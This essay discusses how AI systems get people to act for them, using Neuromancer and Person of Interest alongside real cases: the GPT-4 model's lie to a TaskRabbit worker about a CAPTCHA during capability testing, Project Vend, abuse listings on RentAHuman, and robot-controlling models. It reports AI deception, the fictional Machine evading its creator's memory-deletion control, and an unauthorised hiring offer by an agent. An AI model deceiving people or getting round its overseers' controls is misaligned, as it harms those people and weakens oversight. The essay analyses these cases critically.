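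Armitage, one of Wintermute's helpers, was once Colonel Willis Corto, the only survivor of a raid on a Soviet computer centre. After learning that his own government had sent the team in knowing it would probably fail, Corto killed his handler and disappeared into the criminal underworld, where he had a mental breakdown. Wintermute needed a human who could recruit Case in person, so it found Corto and built a new personality, the calm and competent Armitage, over what remained of the old one.

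*William Gibson*, another university study guide (Brians, 2016), suggests that Armitage is "just a hireling", like Case. Both men control their own bodies, and neither knows the whole plan. But Case knows that someone is blackmailing him, whereas Armitage, who gives the orders, is a false self that Wintermute gave to Corto, who never agreed to anything. The Puppet Master instead gave a refuse collector a false family to work for.

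Wintermute uses a milder version of this on Case. It can read his memories but not his thoughts, so it has to guess what he will do from his memories and a psychological profile. It finds a memory of a burnt wasps' nest, puts the nest in his dreams and tells him the nest resembles the Tessier-Ashpools. It wants Case to hate the family instead of Wintermute, because he is more likely to finish the job if he is angry.

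### Corto comes back

The crew starts to fail as soon as the burglary begins. Armitage's personality breaks down and Corto returns, believing that he is back in the raid. Wintermute predicted this and warned Case, but it can't repair Armitage. When Corto tries to leave in a lifeboat, Wintermute jams the hatch open and kills him.

Peter Riviera, an illusionist, goes ahead to win over 3Jane and let the others in. He sides with her instead, as the Maximoffs turned on Ultron, though with less justification. Taciuch's notes describe a man who takes sexual pleasure in betraying people and had supplied a torturer in Istanbul with victims. Wintermute presumably knew this and hired him because 3Jane would find him interesting. Molly then collapses from a leg injury she suffered during the Dixie theft, and 3Jane captures her.

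Case rescues the plan by improvising. He goes into the villa with Maelcum, a pilot, and tells 3Jane about a grey beach he has just seen in a simulation. She recognises it as a place that mattered to her mother and begins to take his side. Wintermute probably did not plan this, since Neuromancer created the simulation to try to trap Case. Under pressure from Case and Molly, 3Jane says the word.

Case takes a risk that few employees face, because Wintermute will cease to exist as soon as he finishes the work. He also can't judge its character. When he asks Dixie about its motives, Dixie says that "it's not human. And you can't get a handle on it", a line that SuperSummary treats as the book's most important statement about AI. The merged AI does pay everyone and wipes the records of their crimes. It also teaches Case's brain to dissolve the bonds holding the toxin sacs, which Armitage is no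 longer alive to do. Case could not have forced the AI to do any of this, and LitCharts finds its conduct surprising.

### An office that remembers for the Machine

In *Person of Interest*, Harold Finch builds the Machine for the US government to predict terrorist attacks from camera footage, phone calls and emails. It becomes attached to him, as a child does to a parent, and starts changing its own code to look after him. Finch thinks the world needs a machine, not a person, so he programs it to delete its memories and identity every midnight, and it restarts 1.618 seconds later.

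In the episode "Zero Day" (2013), the Machine gets round the nightly deletion of its memories by inventing a businessman called Ernest Thornhill. According to the fan-written Person of Interest Wiki's *Ernest Thornhill*, he opens a bank account with one penny and has $20 million within 24 hours. He uses the money to set up a data-entry company. Each night before the deletion, the Machine prints out its memories there, and the staff type them back in the next day.

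The Machine can trade shares and write emails, so it can become rich and run a company without help, but Finch's deletion command erases its memory at midnight. The command can't erase paper records, but someone has to type them back in. A viewer commenting on Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest* (2013) asks why the Machine doesn't just copy everything to a data centre. That would be sensible unless the command also deleted the copies there. The best justification for using paper may be that an office full of it looks better on television.

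Finch and his partner John Reese, a former CIA agent, visit the company under false names. From the synopsis in MetaFilter's *Person of Interest* (2024), this is roughly what the people connected with Thornhill know:

- The typists know that they copy sheets of apparent gibberish, printed on old dot-matrix printers, into a computer. None of those the police question has ever met Thornhill.
- His secretary knows that he is away on business.
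- A driver knows that Thornhill has hired a car to bring him from the airport.

The recruited people all understand what they are doing but are deceived about whom they are doing it for. A typist in Person of Interest could work for years, type every character correctly and never learn that the Machine exists, because the job doesn't require understanding the text. The sheets are in Base64, a common way of writing computer data as ordinary letters, digits and symbols. Even Finch, who built the Machine, sees only people moving data pointlessly from one computer to another.

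Root and Finch work out the office's purpose between them. Root, a hacker who wants to free the Machine, sees the code on the screens and realises that the Machine is having its own contents typed back in. Finch knows why this is necessary because he wrote the command that deletes those contents.

The office can't save much. A good typist who enters 300 characters a minute types 144,000 characters in eight hours. Each Base64 character carries six bits, so that comes to about 108 kilobytes. A hundred typists could restore about 11 megabytes, or a few photographs from a phone. The Machine must therefore be choosing a small part of each day to keep, as some commenters on Doux Reviews conclude. They compare it to the man in the film *Memento* who can't form new memories and leaves himself notes.

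The typists would also make mistakes, and they wouldn't notice a wrong character in gibberish the way they would notice a misspelt word in a letter. At one mistake per thousand keystrokes, each typist would put 144 errors into the Machine's memory every day. Real data-entry firms often have two people type the same page and compare the results, but doing that here would halve the amount of memory the office could save. Root believes that the daily loss and reloading have almost crippled the Machine's personality, and errors by a hundred tired typists could easily have added to the damage.

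### What would give the office away

A typist who stayed late might see the printers producing the next day's work and wonder why a company would print a file only to have it typed in again. One who knew some programming might recognise the text as Base64, but reading it would be harder, since the Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine* describes the memories as encrypted.

The money is more suspicious than the typing. To turn a penny into $20 million in a day, Thornhill had to double it about 31 times, or once every 47 minutes. A bank should question that growth, and an accountant might also ask who the company's customers are.

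In the episode, Thornhill has also been buying payphone companies, because if the Machine crashes, it will call a payphone and give whoever answers full control of it for 24 hours. Decima, a private intelligence firm attacking the Machine with a virus, wants that call, so it decides to kill him. One of its men sends a drone to blow up Thornhill's car. The back seat is empty, but the driver, who knew the least about the danger, goes to hospital.

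Finch then checks Thornhill. Thornhill's photograph is a blend of photographs of three other people. His last email was sent from a public park, but the security cameras show nobody at that spot. The typists and the secretary are real people and would pass any check, but their boss would not. Wintermute avoided this problem by using a living man as its front, although a living man can have a breakdown.

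The typists could stop the scheme by staying at home. If they knew this, they would have great power over the Machine and could ask for almost any wage, but they think the work is meaningless, so they have no bargaining power.

The viewer who suggested a data centre also asks how the Machine knows, once it has been erased, that it ever had those memories. Perhaps it doesn't need to know, because the staff arrive at nine and start typing whether or not it remembers hiring them. By evening it has recovered enough to print the next batch. If nobody came in one day, the Machine wouldn't notice, because it would have no earlier memories, and it wouldn't know to print anything that night. It would lose that day, but it would recover the earlier ones when the typists came back, as long as somebody had kept the old sheets.

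### Helpers who know about the Machine

Root helps the Machine without needing a wage or a cover story. She thinks it is alive and that Finch has been murdering it. When the Machine calls, Finch splits the line so that Root and Reese both answer, and for the next day it gives them spoken directions. It later gives Root the title "Analog Interface".

Root's devotion to the Machine doesn't make her obedient. She threatens to kill Grace, Finch's former fiancée, to get his help in saving the Machine. The Machine had once rewritten its own code to take care of Finch, so it probably wouldn't have suggested this.

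Even with willing helpers, the Machine can't always explain itself. Finch programmed it never to state its own location, so when Reese needs to find it, it sends him a code that leads to a book in Finch's library, as MetaFilter recounts. It normally identifies people only by their social security numbers, without saying whether they are victims or killers. It once warns the government about Owen Matthews because an assassin plans to crash a plane to kill him, but officials assume the concern is that his testimony could embarrass them. Because they misunderstand the warning, the Machine has to get Reese onto the plane to prevent the crash.

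People who know too little can also carry out a bad order effectively. After Finch rebuilds the Machine in the fifth season, it loses its sense of time, mistakes its own team for a threat and sends an assassin after Reese. Finch would have told the Machine it was wrong, but a hired killer has no reason to do so.

Staff at a second Thornhill company install boxes along the country's power lines, and the Machine, the AI on the heroes' side, moves itself into them. It forbids the installers to look inside. According to the *Person of Interest* Wiki, one installer looks and then disappears.

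Samaritan, a rival AI, has many more people and uses them more ruthlessly. John Greer of Decima switches it on and commits himself to its cause, and armed operatives do its work. In "The Cold War", it talks to Root through a young boy at a school. The A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest* calls him a "Samaritan-controlled child", but he seems only to speak its words, and there is no sign that it moves his muscles as STEM moves Grey's. He is still a poor example of a volunteer, because a child can't weigh up what it means to speak for Samaritan. Root would also be reluctant to shoot a child, and Proteus was counting on the same reluctance when it gave its offspring the face of a little girl.

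Greer eventually gives his life in an attempt to kill Finch. Reese gives his life for the Machine's side at the end of the series, when someone has to stay on a roof to upload a copy of it as a missile approaches. Thornhill could hire snipers to help Reese that day, but he would have struggled to hire anyone to take Reese's place.

### Isabella volunteers

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), Theodore, a lonely letter-writer, is in love with Samantha, an AI operating system that talks to him through an earpiece. Samantha worries about having no body and finds Isabella, a young woman who has heard about the relationship and wants to be part of it. Nobody pays, threatens or deceives Isabella. She comes to Theodore's flat wearing a tiny camera and an earpiece, and silently acts out Samantha's part while Samantha speaks to him.

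Isabella does everything Samantha has asked, but Theodore finds it hard to say he loves Samantha while looking at a stranger. Then he notices Isabella's lip quiver and stops. She shuts herself in the bathroom in tears, ashamed of her lip, and he sends her home.

An AI in full control of a host's face could perhaps have kept the lip still. But the movement was Isabella's own, and it reminded Theodore that a third person in the room had feelings about what was happening. Isabella had agreed to take part, while Theodore had mostly given in to Samantha.

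The arrangement also gives Samantha very little. A camera and a microphone can transmit what Isabella sees and hears, but not what she feels when Theodore touches her. Samantha wanted a body partly for its own sake, and a helper can't give it one. Later in the film, Samantha says it is glad not to have a body, because a body would tie it to one time and place.

### Helpers compared with hosts

Helpers are easier to get than hosts, and they bring skills and knowledge that the AI lacks. STEM fights far better than Grey, so it gains from controlling his limbs. But Wintermute couldn't have persuaded 3Jane by controlling Case's mouth, because Wintermute didn't know about the beach.

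Human helpers can also keep working when the AI cannot reach them. When Finch enters the National Security Agency's headquarters to release a virus against Samaritan, the building blocks the Machine's transmissions like a Faraday cage. He continues alone until his colleagues Reese and Shaw connect a modem inside so that the Machine can reach him again. By contrast, one of Will Caster's hybrids dies when RIFT cuts him off from the network.

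Case couldn't have improvised if he had understood as little as the typists, but the more a helper understands, the more damage they can do by changing sides or talking to the police. The retyping scheme avoids the choice of how much to tell helpers only because typing is so mechanical. Most work in the physical world goes wrong in ways that somebody on the spot has to deal with, so an AI agent that hires a stranger for a real errand also has to decide how much to tell them.

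STEM wanted Grey's mind to break because he could still fight it for control of his hand, but Wintermute needed Armitage to stay sane. When Armitage broke down, Wintermute could only open the hatch and eject him into space.

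## Real AI agents that hire people

Wintermute finds, pays and manages its crew by itself, but the first well-known attempt by a real AI system to get a stranger's help relied on people at nearly every step. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. One task involved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

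The model made up the lie, but it couldn't browse the web, so a researcher did the clicking and typing. The researchers had also steered it towards TaskRabbit, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in *Did GPT-4 Hire And Then Lie To a Task Rabbit Worker to Solve a CAPTCHA?* (2023). The model contributed little besides the messages, although people often retell this as the story of an AI that hired someone and lied to them. Still, the messages were good enough to make the worker drop a correct suspicion after one sentence.

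In *Project Vend* in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the fridge for an hourly fee. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claude into discounts. On 1 April, Claude said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff pointed out that a language model can't do this, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team. Claude seems to have forgotten that it had no body, and it had shown no wish for one.

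In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase, with newer models, better tools for tracking stock and another AI agent as chief executive. The shop mostly stopped losing money and opened branches in New York and London. After an employee reported thefts, Claude offered to hire them as a security officer at $10 an hour. Nobody had authorised the offer, and the wage was below California's legal minimum.

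### How an agent books a person

Both models could call on people only because somebody had arranged it in advance. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, offers a similar arrangement to anyone with an AI agent. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a payment account. The website's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, has the slogan "Give your AI a body." Its founders are Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani, two newly graduated software engineers, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Chi sono i nuovi “braccianti” dell'IA (fra cui diversi italiani)?* (2026).

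An agent can connect to the site through an API, which is a defined way for one program to request something from another. It can also use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside services. A booking then goes roughly like this:

1. The agent searches people's profiles by skill, location and hourly rate, or publishes a listing that states the task, the price and how many workers it wants.
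2. People apply, and the agent or its owner chooses among them.
3. The client's money goes into escrow, which means that a third party holds it until the work is finished.
4. The worker does the job and sends proof, such as a photograph or a video.
5. The agent or its owner approves the proof, and the worker receives the money.

Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains pour agir dans le monde* explains that the site adds 18 per cent to the client's bill, so a $100 job costs $118. An agent can handle every one of the five steps except the job itself, but its owner has to connect it and provide the money.

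The agent is weakest at checking proof that a job was done. It can't visit the shop it has sent someone to photograph, so it has to rely on the picture, which might be a month old. One early listing was for photographs of a glacier with the location data left in the file. Location data would help catch a lazy worker, but a worker who knows how to edit it could still fake it.

A better example of what such an agent could be good for comes from a convention. Semafor, citing WIRED, describes an agent that was helping to run the event, noticed that the beer was running low, and paid someone to bring more. Semafor also mentions AI safety campaigners' warning that an AI without a body could become an existential threat by paying people to work for it. The beer delivery is a long way from that, but the agent did notice a physical problem and get a person to fix it.

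### The first 303 listings

The most detailed study of the site is *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026). Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 listings that were public on 20 February 2026, in the site's third week. According to the site's records, people had posted 204 of them through the ordinary web pages, while 52 came through the API and 47 through MCP. Mehta and Deshkumar call the 99 API and MCP listings, 32.7 per cent of the total, programmatic.

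The figure shows how listings reached the site, but it is much weaker evidence of who decided to hire somebody. A programmatic listing may not come from an autonomous AI. A person can write ten advertisements and post them through the API with a short script, or use an agent through MCP and approve every word before it is sent. The figure could also understate automation, because software can operate a web browser and look like a person.

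Mehta and Deshkumar looked for other signs of automation. Half the gaps between successive programmatic listings were shorter than four minutes, while the equivalent figure for web listings was about 34 minutes. The busiest MCP account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". Many titles were nearly identical. One set of listings gave an address beginning 127.0.0.1 as the place to send results. Such an address always refers to the computer using it, so a worker would have sent the results to their own machine.

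This is good evidence that software posted the listings, and the last example suggests that nobody read them first. It's weaker evidence that an AI chose the task, since a script can post just as quickly and with as little checking. The account name "Claude" doesn't prove it, because anyone can type that name.

The median price was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings paid under $10. Physical work was rare, even though the site promises AI a body. About 92 per cent of the tasks allowed remote work. That leaves roughly 25 that didn't, although the paper counts only 14 on-site jobs.

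In one of the remote jobs, an MCP account called "Bubo Dangerson" offered $90 for a 3D design of a robot shell, with exact dimensions, screw positions and holes for cameras. The listing included the line "I need a body." Ultron also needed a body designed, but he enslaved a geneticist to get it, while Bubo offered payment and drew 31 applicants. Mehta and Deshkumar think the technical detail and the speed of posting are signs that an AI wrote the listing. But the account's owner may have just wanted a case for a robot and found the wording funny, and there isn't enough in the listing to tell which explanation is right.

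### How many people got work

The study's figures for completed work are inconsistent. A single listing can ask for many workers, and the 303 listings offered 12,049 places in total. The paper states that 295 of the listings, or 97.4 per cent, had been at least partly filled. This is plainly a mistake, because the paper's own breakdown shows that 295 is the number of places filled, or 2.4 per cent of the total. A table elsewhere in the paper gives a fill rate of 0.8 per cent. Both 2.4 and 0.8 per cent are tiny, so the conclusion still holds.

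The number of applications is also uncertain, because the text gives 50,953 and the table gives 29,953. The smaller number is probably right, since the table's separate counts for web, API and MCP listings add up to it. Even so, there were about 100 applications for every place filled.

Some of the large numbers in the press may also count places rather than listings. At the time of the study, the homepage advertised 12,049 "total bounties". "Bounties" is the site's word for listings, but 12,049 is exactly the number of places in the 303 listings. The 11,000 job ads that Semafor reports may therefore have been places too, in which case one advertiser who wants 500 people to follow an Instagram account would count as 500 jobs.

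Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those had filled no places. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that requesters trick workers into doing the task to support their applications, then close the listing without accepting or paying anyone. To test this, one of the pair applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page. He followed the page and sent a screenshot, but nobody accepted his application or paid him.

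That is a single attempt, and the 35 empty listings also have more ordinary possible explanations. A requester might mark a job as completed to get rid of it, or might pay the worker outside the site. But the trick would work, because escrow protects workers only after someone has accepted them. The requester gets a real person's click without paying, and the worker can complain only to an account that may be a program.

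### Six kinds of abuse

Each researcher read all 303 listings separately and marked those that looked like a security risk. They agreed on most of them, discussed the rest, and sorted the risky ones into six classes.

| Kind of abuse | Listings | Median price | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Create new Gmail accounts and register them with a phone service |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Sit job interviews and daily meetings as somebody else |
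| Reconnaissance and checking | 12 | $10 | Telephone a public library and report its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account, with room for 500 workers |
| Getting round login codes | 1 | $60 | Help with a one-time passcode |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through the requester's link |

The paper's summary gives $25 as the median cost of buying this abuse, but that is the median for all listings, including harmless ones. Thirty of the 35 cases in the table belong to classes with a median of $13 or less, so most of the abuse was cheaper than that figure suggests. The total number of cases is also unclear, because the table's six classes add up to 35 but a later part of the paper counts 51.

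The account fraud and impersonation are serious. The person sitting the interviews had to show "discretion and confidentiality at all times", for a total price of $1,800, and a related listing attracted 72 applicants. Reconnaissance is a much looser category. Seven of its 12 listings came from a system that paid people to phone an organisation and confirm details such as when a library opens. Another listing was for someone to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them, which is far more worrying.

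The class also includes a request from an agent called "Clawdia" for someone to meet its owner, David, at the door of Soho House in Barcelona at exactly 7.30 pm and hand him a cold Pepsi. Both researchers marked this as relevant to security because the agent had specified a time, a place and a target. But an ordinary pizza order also specifies all three, and the target here was the agent's own owner.

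The listings show that dishonest people found the site within days. This is not very surprising, because earlier research cited in the paper found that about 30 per cent of jobs on the freelance site Freelancer.com, where people did all the hiring, involved abuse such as creating accounts or solving CAPTCHAs. Even the higher count of 51 would be only 17 per cent of the listings on RentAHuman. An agent adds the ability to post jobs, choose workers and collect results without anyone watching. In the clearest frauds in the study, a person appears to have come up with the plan, and software at most helped carry it out faster.

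Simple filters might have stopped much of the abuse. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules, such as flagging any listing that asks for new accounts or moves the conversation to WhatsApp. The rules caught all 51 cases and flagged only one harmless listing. But they wrote the rules after labelling the same 303 listings, so the result may overstate how well the rules would work on new ones. A fraudster who knew the rules could also reword the advertisement. Still, even a crude filter would have been better than none, because the site was letting through requests for 100 accounts with shared passwords.

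### Many profiles and few jobs

RentAHuman had about 392,000 registered people by 11 February 2026, according to Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026). Only a fraction of them had connected the cryptocurrency wallet they needed to receive money. A $40 errand to collect a parcel in San Francisco went undone for days. The worldwide total doesn't show how many people are available at the place and time an agent needs them.

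WIRED's Reece Rogers offered himself for hire that month and earned nothing in two days, as he recounts in *I Tried RentAHuman, Where AI Agents Hired Me to Hype Their AI Startups* (2026). An agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic. He accepted, then discovered that the delivery was publicity for a start-up. When he stopped replying, the agent, which could send messages for almost no money, sent him ten in under a day.

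By October 2026, the site claimed more than 787,000 profiles. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, found much less evidence of work. In Budapest, someone was paid $70 to stand in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". The client was in fact a human, the artist Peter Weiler, who was trying out the site. In Porto, someone earned €9 by walking in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it, for a listing that gave no reason for the task.

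Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined 779 listings and found that 676 were labelled "human", 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, and 31 were labelled "other". Agents therefore account for about 9 per cent, if the labels are right. Nobody outside the site can check them, and earlier labels looked unreliable. In February, the equivalent label read "human" on 300 of 303 listings, including every one that had arrived through the API or MCP. An earlier figure of 33 per cent counted listings posted programmatically, whereas the 9 per cent counts listings labelled as an agent's or bot's, so the drop doesn't show that agents have left.

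The jobs do seem to have become more physical. In-person errands made up 48.5 per cent of YeckehZaare's sample, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas*. Part of the rise since February may again come from a different way of counting, because the earlier study might have counted some errands as remote work if they could be done in any city.

Four workers told the Spanish newspaper El País that no AI had ever hired them. One, Gustavo Pérez Tempranillo, was never paid for some tasks and had to chase payment for others. His balance was three dollars. Another applied to make a video for about $300 and never got an answer. YeckehZaare concludes that the site has proved that many people are willing to take orders from AI agents, but hasn't proved that many agents are hiring. He expects more hiring once agents can act and pay on their own.

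iProfesional also reports a useful test from Pérez Tempranillo for deciding when an AI has really hired someone. If a user tells an agent to find and hire a craftsman, the user has made the decision and the agent has handled the paperwork. It is different if the user asks for a finished website and the agent, unprompted, decides that a human designer should draw the logo. By this test the convention's beer may count, if nobody told the agent to order it, and Weiler's sign doesn't. Most published listings don't include enough information to apply the test at all.

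The shortage of jobs doesn't prove that agents have overcome the physical-world bottleneck, or that they can't. An agent that can order beer from a delivery app has little reason to use RentAHuman. The site would be most useful for odd errands that no existing business offers, and so far people have thought of few worth paying for.

### Persuasion without pay

An agent can't buy every kind of help and would have to persuade people to give the rest. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

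A donation is a better test than an opinion poll because it costs the giver something. But giving to charity is legal, quick and widely admired. If an agent asks someone to break a rule at work, that person has reasons to refuse that a donor doesn't, and may have colleagues to consult. In an August 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the person who maintained a piece of software refused to give in to an agent's pressure.

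In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail set out to kill the Queen with a crossbow after telling his AI companion on the app Replika that he was an assassin. It replied that it was impressed, and when he doubted himself, it told him he could do it. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), the judge found that this encouragement was part of the reason he went ahead. Chail was mentally ill and brought the plan to the chatbot himself, so the case is a poor guide to whether an AI could recruit someone who had no such plan. But it shows that a chatbot's encouragement can contribute to a crime even without payment.

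### Who answers for a hired errand

A worker on RentAHuman usually sees one task but not its purpose, like the Machine's typists in *Person of Interest*. Krook, a legal scholar, asks what happens under UK law when the hidden purpose is a crime. He starts with the "innocent agent", a legal term for a person who unknowingly carries out someone else's crime. In an old English case, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and passed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders, not his wife, of murdering the child.

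A hired worker's guilt likewise depends mostly on what they know. Suppose an agent hires one person to rent a van and another to drive it somewhere, and the agent's owner then uses the van to rob a bank. Both jobs are legal in themselves, so the workers would be guilty of helping only if they knew the essential facts of the robbery, although a court might treat someone who carefully avoided asking as if they had known. A worker who phones a library about its opening hours therefore faces little legal risk, but one who attends interviews under another name and has promised to be discreet about it would struggle to claim ignorance.

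A person who gives an agent a lawful instruction is harder to blame than the robber. In one of Krook's scenarios, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people online to register the company and arrange meetings. The user didn't intend a crime, and the developer may not have foreseen one. The agent can't be guilty, because the law treats it as software. The workers are guilty only if they understood the scheme. But if the user is anonymous, the workers may be the only people the police can find, which gives the police a strong motive to blame them.

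Krook calls this a responsibility gap and tries to measure it. He takes five scenarios with four parties in each and finds that the party isn't liable in nine of the 20 outcomes. The pyramid scheme is a more convincing argument than this count, which makes the gap look larger than it is. Five of the nine are the AI agent, which can't be liable in any scenario, and only one party has to be guilty for someone to answer for a crime.

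Among other remedies, he proposes strict liability for users and workers where the risks are common knowledge. They would be liable without proof of intent or carelessness. He compares the user to the keeper of a dangerous animal, who has to pay for the damage when it escapes. This seems reasonable for a user, who chose the agent, gave it money and set it loose, but harsh on the workers. Someone earning $10 for a phone call can't investigate the client, and in February the site itself would have labelled the client as human, wrongly or at least unreliably.

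In *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*, Umang Bhatt, who works on trustworthy AI at the University of Cambridge, describes people as becoming a "Human API", a menu of requests that an agent can make when it needs eyes, hands or a signature. He wants workers to know when an AI is directing them, to have a minimum rate of pay, and to be free to refuse unsafe or intrusive tasks. He is most concerned about agents that ask a person to confirm a decision so that the person takes the blame. He argues that the developer should stay liable in those cases because clicking "yes" is not informed consent.

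RentAHuman's terms give a third answer, making the client responsible for what the agent does and for paying anyone it hires, according to Clubic. This is probably the most workable rule for ordinary errands, since the client sets the goal and can set a spending limit. It makes more sense to hold developers responsible when an agent does something that its user neither asked for nor could have expected, as in the pyramid scheme. Neither rule helps much if the client can't be traced, so the site would need to identify its clients before letting their agents hire anyone.

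Telling workers that their employer is an AI would help less than it seems, because a human fraudster can hide the purpose of a job just as well. The people who applied to create email accounts needed to know what the accounts were for. The client's name and a stated purpose would be more useful. A criminal would lie about both, but the lie would help show that the worker was innocent.

Bhatt also worries about people who never signed up to any site. Suppose an agent needs its owner's Social Security number to apply for a credit card while the owner is in a meeting. Old messages may show that the owner's mother has the number and usually answers her phone, so the agent calls her. One user's agent reportedly called more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients. The staff who answered spent a few minutes helping it without having seen a job listing or being paid. Bhatt suggests limiting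 how many such requests an agent can make in an hour and recording whom it asked.

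## Language models that operate robots

An AI agent that could operate a robot wouldn't have to find, pay and check a worker. Language models were bad at operating robots until recently. During 2026 some became good at simple jobs with a robot arm, but they are slow, and in one of the newest tests none of them could load a washing machine.

### Two ways to control a robot

Robotics companies usually train a model for robots and run it on the machine or close to it. Many of these are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn a camera image and an instruction into movements. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes how Google made the first VLA, RT-2, in 2023 by training a language model further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. Its largest version needed four AI chips outside the robot and could send only one to three commands a second. Later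 VLAs are smaller and much faster. One of them, π0, produces a second's worth of movement in 73 milliseconds.

π0 has 3.3 billion parameters, the internal numbers that a model learns in training, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has an estimated trillions. The small model moves quickly and smoothly but is worse at planning long jobs or coping with unfamiliar places. Engineers also have to adapt it to each type of robot.

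A general language model can instead operate the robot from a data centre. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) uses the term "robot-use agent" for a model that uses a robot as a tool in this way, and pictures Claude as "the puppeteer of a robot body". The robot only has to send its sensor readings and accept commands.

### What a ten-second delay does

Suppose a robot-use agent has to put a block into a bowl. One cycle goes like this:

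1. The robot's camera sends a picture, perhaps with the position of the gripper.
2. The model works out where the block is and chooses the next movement.
3. It sends a command, such as a new position for the gripper.
4. Software near the robot calculates how far each joint must turn, and the motors turn them.
5. The camera sends a new picture, which shows whether the gripper has reached the block.

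In the demonstrations that 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes, Astra leaves the joints to ordinary software in just this way.

Choosing the movement takes most of the time. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests at Anthropic, reports that a decision based on one or two images took roughly 5 to 15 seconds. With a high reasoning setting, a typical decision took 15 to 60 seconds.

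Folding a towel on a table might take a model a dozen decisions. At ten seconds each, that is two minutes, plus the time the arm spends moving. This is slow, but the towel stays where the gripper leaves it. If a corner slips, the model can see the mistake in the next picture and needs another decision or two to fix it.

A cup that rolls off a table 75 centimetres high hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds. The model would send its first command more than nine seconds after the cup broke, based on an image of the cup in mid-air. π0 could generate a movement command before the cup landed, but the arm would also need time to reach it.

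Berman and colleagues estimate that a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second to walk, while current models manage fewer than one every two seconds. According to 虎嗅网, when someone connected Astra directly to a four-legged robot's walking controls, at 50 commands a second, it lasted five seconds.

A model can avoid some of the delay by writing a program that runs at the robot's speed, or by giving general directions to a smaller model that can already make the robot walk. It can also send several movements at once. Robocurve, a two-person company that tests robots independently, tried this with Astra and a pair of arms that had to stand three bottles upright. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that better controls raised the successes from five in ten to ten in ten and cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to four, which is still slow for this task.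 The average cost of running the model fell from $164 to $13 an attempt. The model was the same throughout, so the original controls had caused much of the delay.

### Isola's case for robot-use agents

In an essay published on 7 September 2026, Phillip Isola, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recalls three objections that researchers had made to giving language models full control of robots: the models were too slow, judged space poorly, and didn't understand physical cause and effect well enough. He thinks newer models such as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra are starting to overcome these weaknesses.

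The recent tests support Isola most on spatial judgment, because Astra can look at a picture and choose where a gripper should go. They support him least on speed, since Astra averaged about 19 seconds a decision in an Nvidia test, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). Isola lists the models' slow thinking and the limits of internet speed among the remaining problems. He also acknowledges that dedicated systems still perform far better, and that puppeteering may be less reliable than established robot software, which matters most where a mistake could hurt someone. He suspects these limits can be overcome but doesn't explain how.

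Isola's more original point is that new abilities could spread quickly among robots. When each type of robot needs its own model, every improvement has to be engineered separately. A robot-use agent isn't tuned to any one robot, so a software update that gives it access to a robot's sensors and motors could be enough to let it operate that robot. The owner wouldn't need to buy new sensors, motors or chips, and later improvements to the model would reach the robot without any work on the robot itself. Ultron gained its first robots in much the same way, because Stark had already connected them. Isola mentions that hackers might also exploit such a connection.

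This seems right about control, but the robot's hardware still limits what a model can do with it. No model can make a robot vacuum cleaner pick up a cup. The robot's maker also has to be willing to let outside software control it.

Other researchers doubt that a model in a data centre can control a robot on its own. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory for robot safety, argue that part of a robot's AI will always have to run in a fast loop close to the motors. Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University told reporters that robots still need small models on board that work without a constant connection. It seems most likely that robots will have both, with the large model choosing what to do and the small one doing it. OpenAI has nevertheless closed its separate robotics team and moved the staff into its general research and applications divisions, partly because Astra worked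 so well on robots. It is also developing a humanoid robot, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes to show in 2027.

Where the model runs also affects who can stop it. A robot that depends on a remote model stops receiving commands when someone cuts the connection or the AI company closes the account. Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down robots that run their own models might mean visiting warehouses, hospitals and people's homes. Remote models, which Isola expects to spread fastest in robots, would therefore be easier to switch off, at least while the robot's owner or the AI company wanted to.

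### Robot dogs, butter and plates

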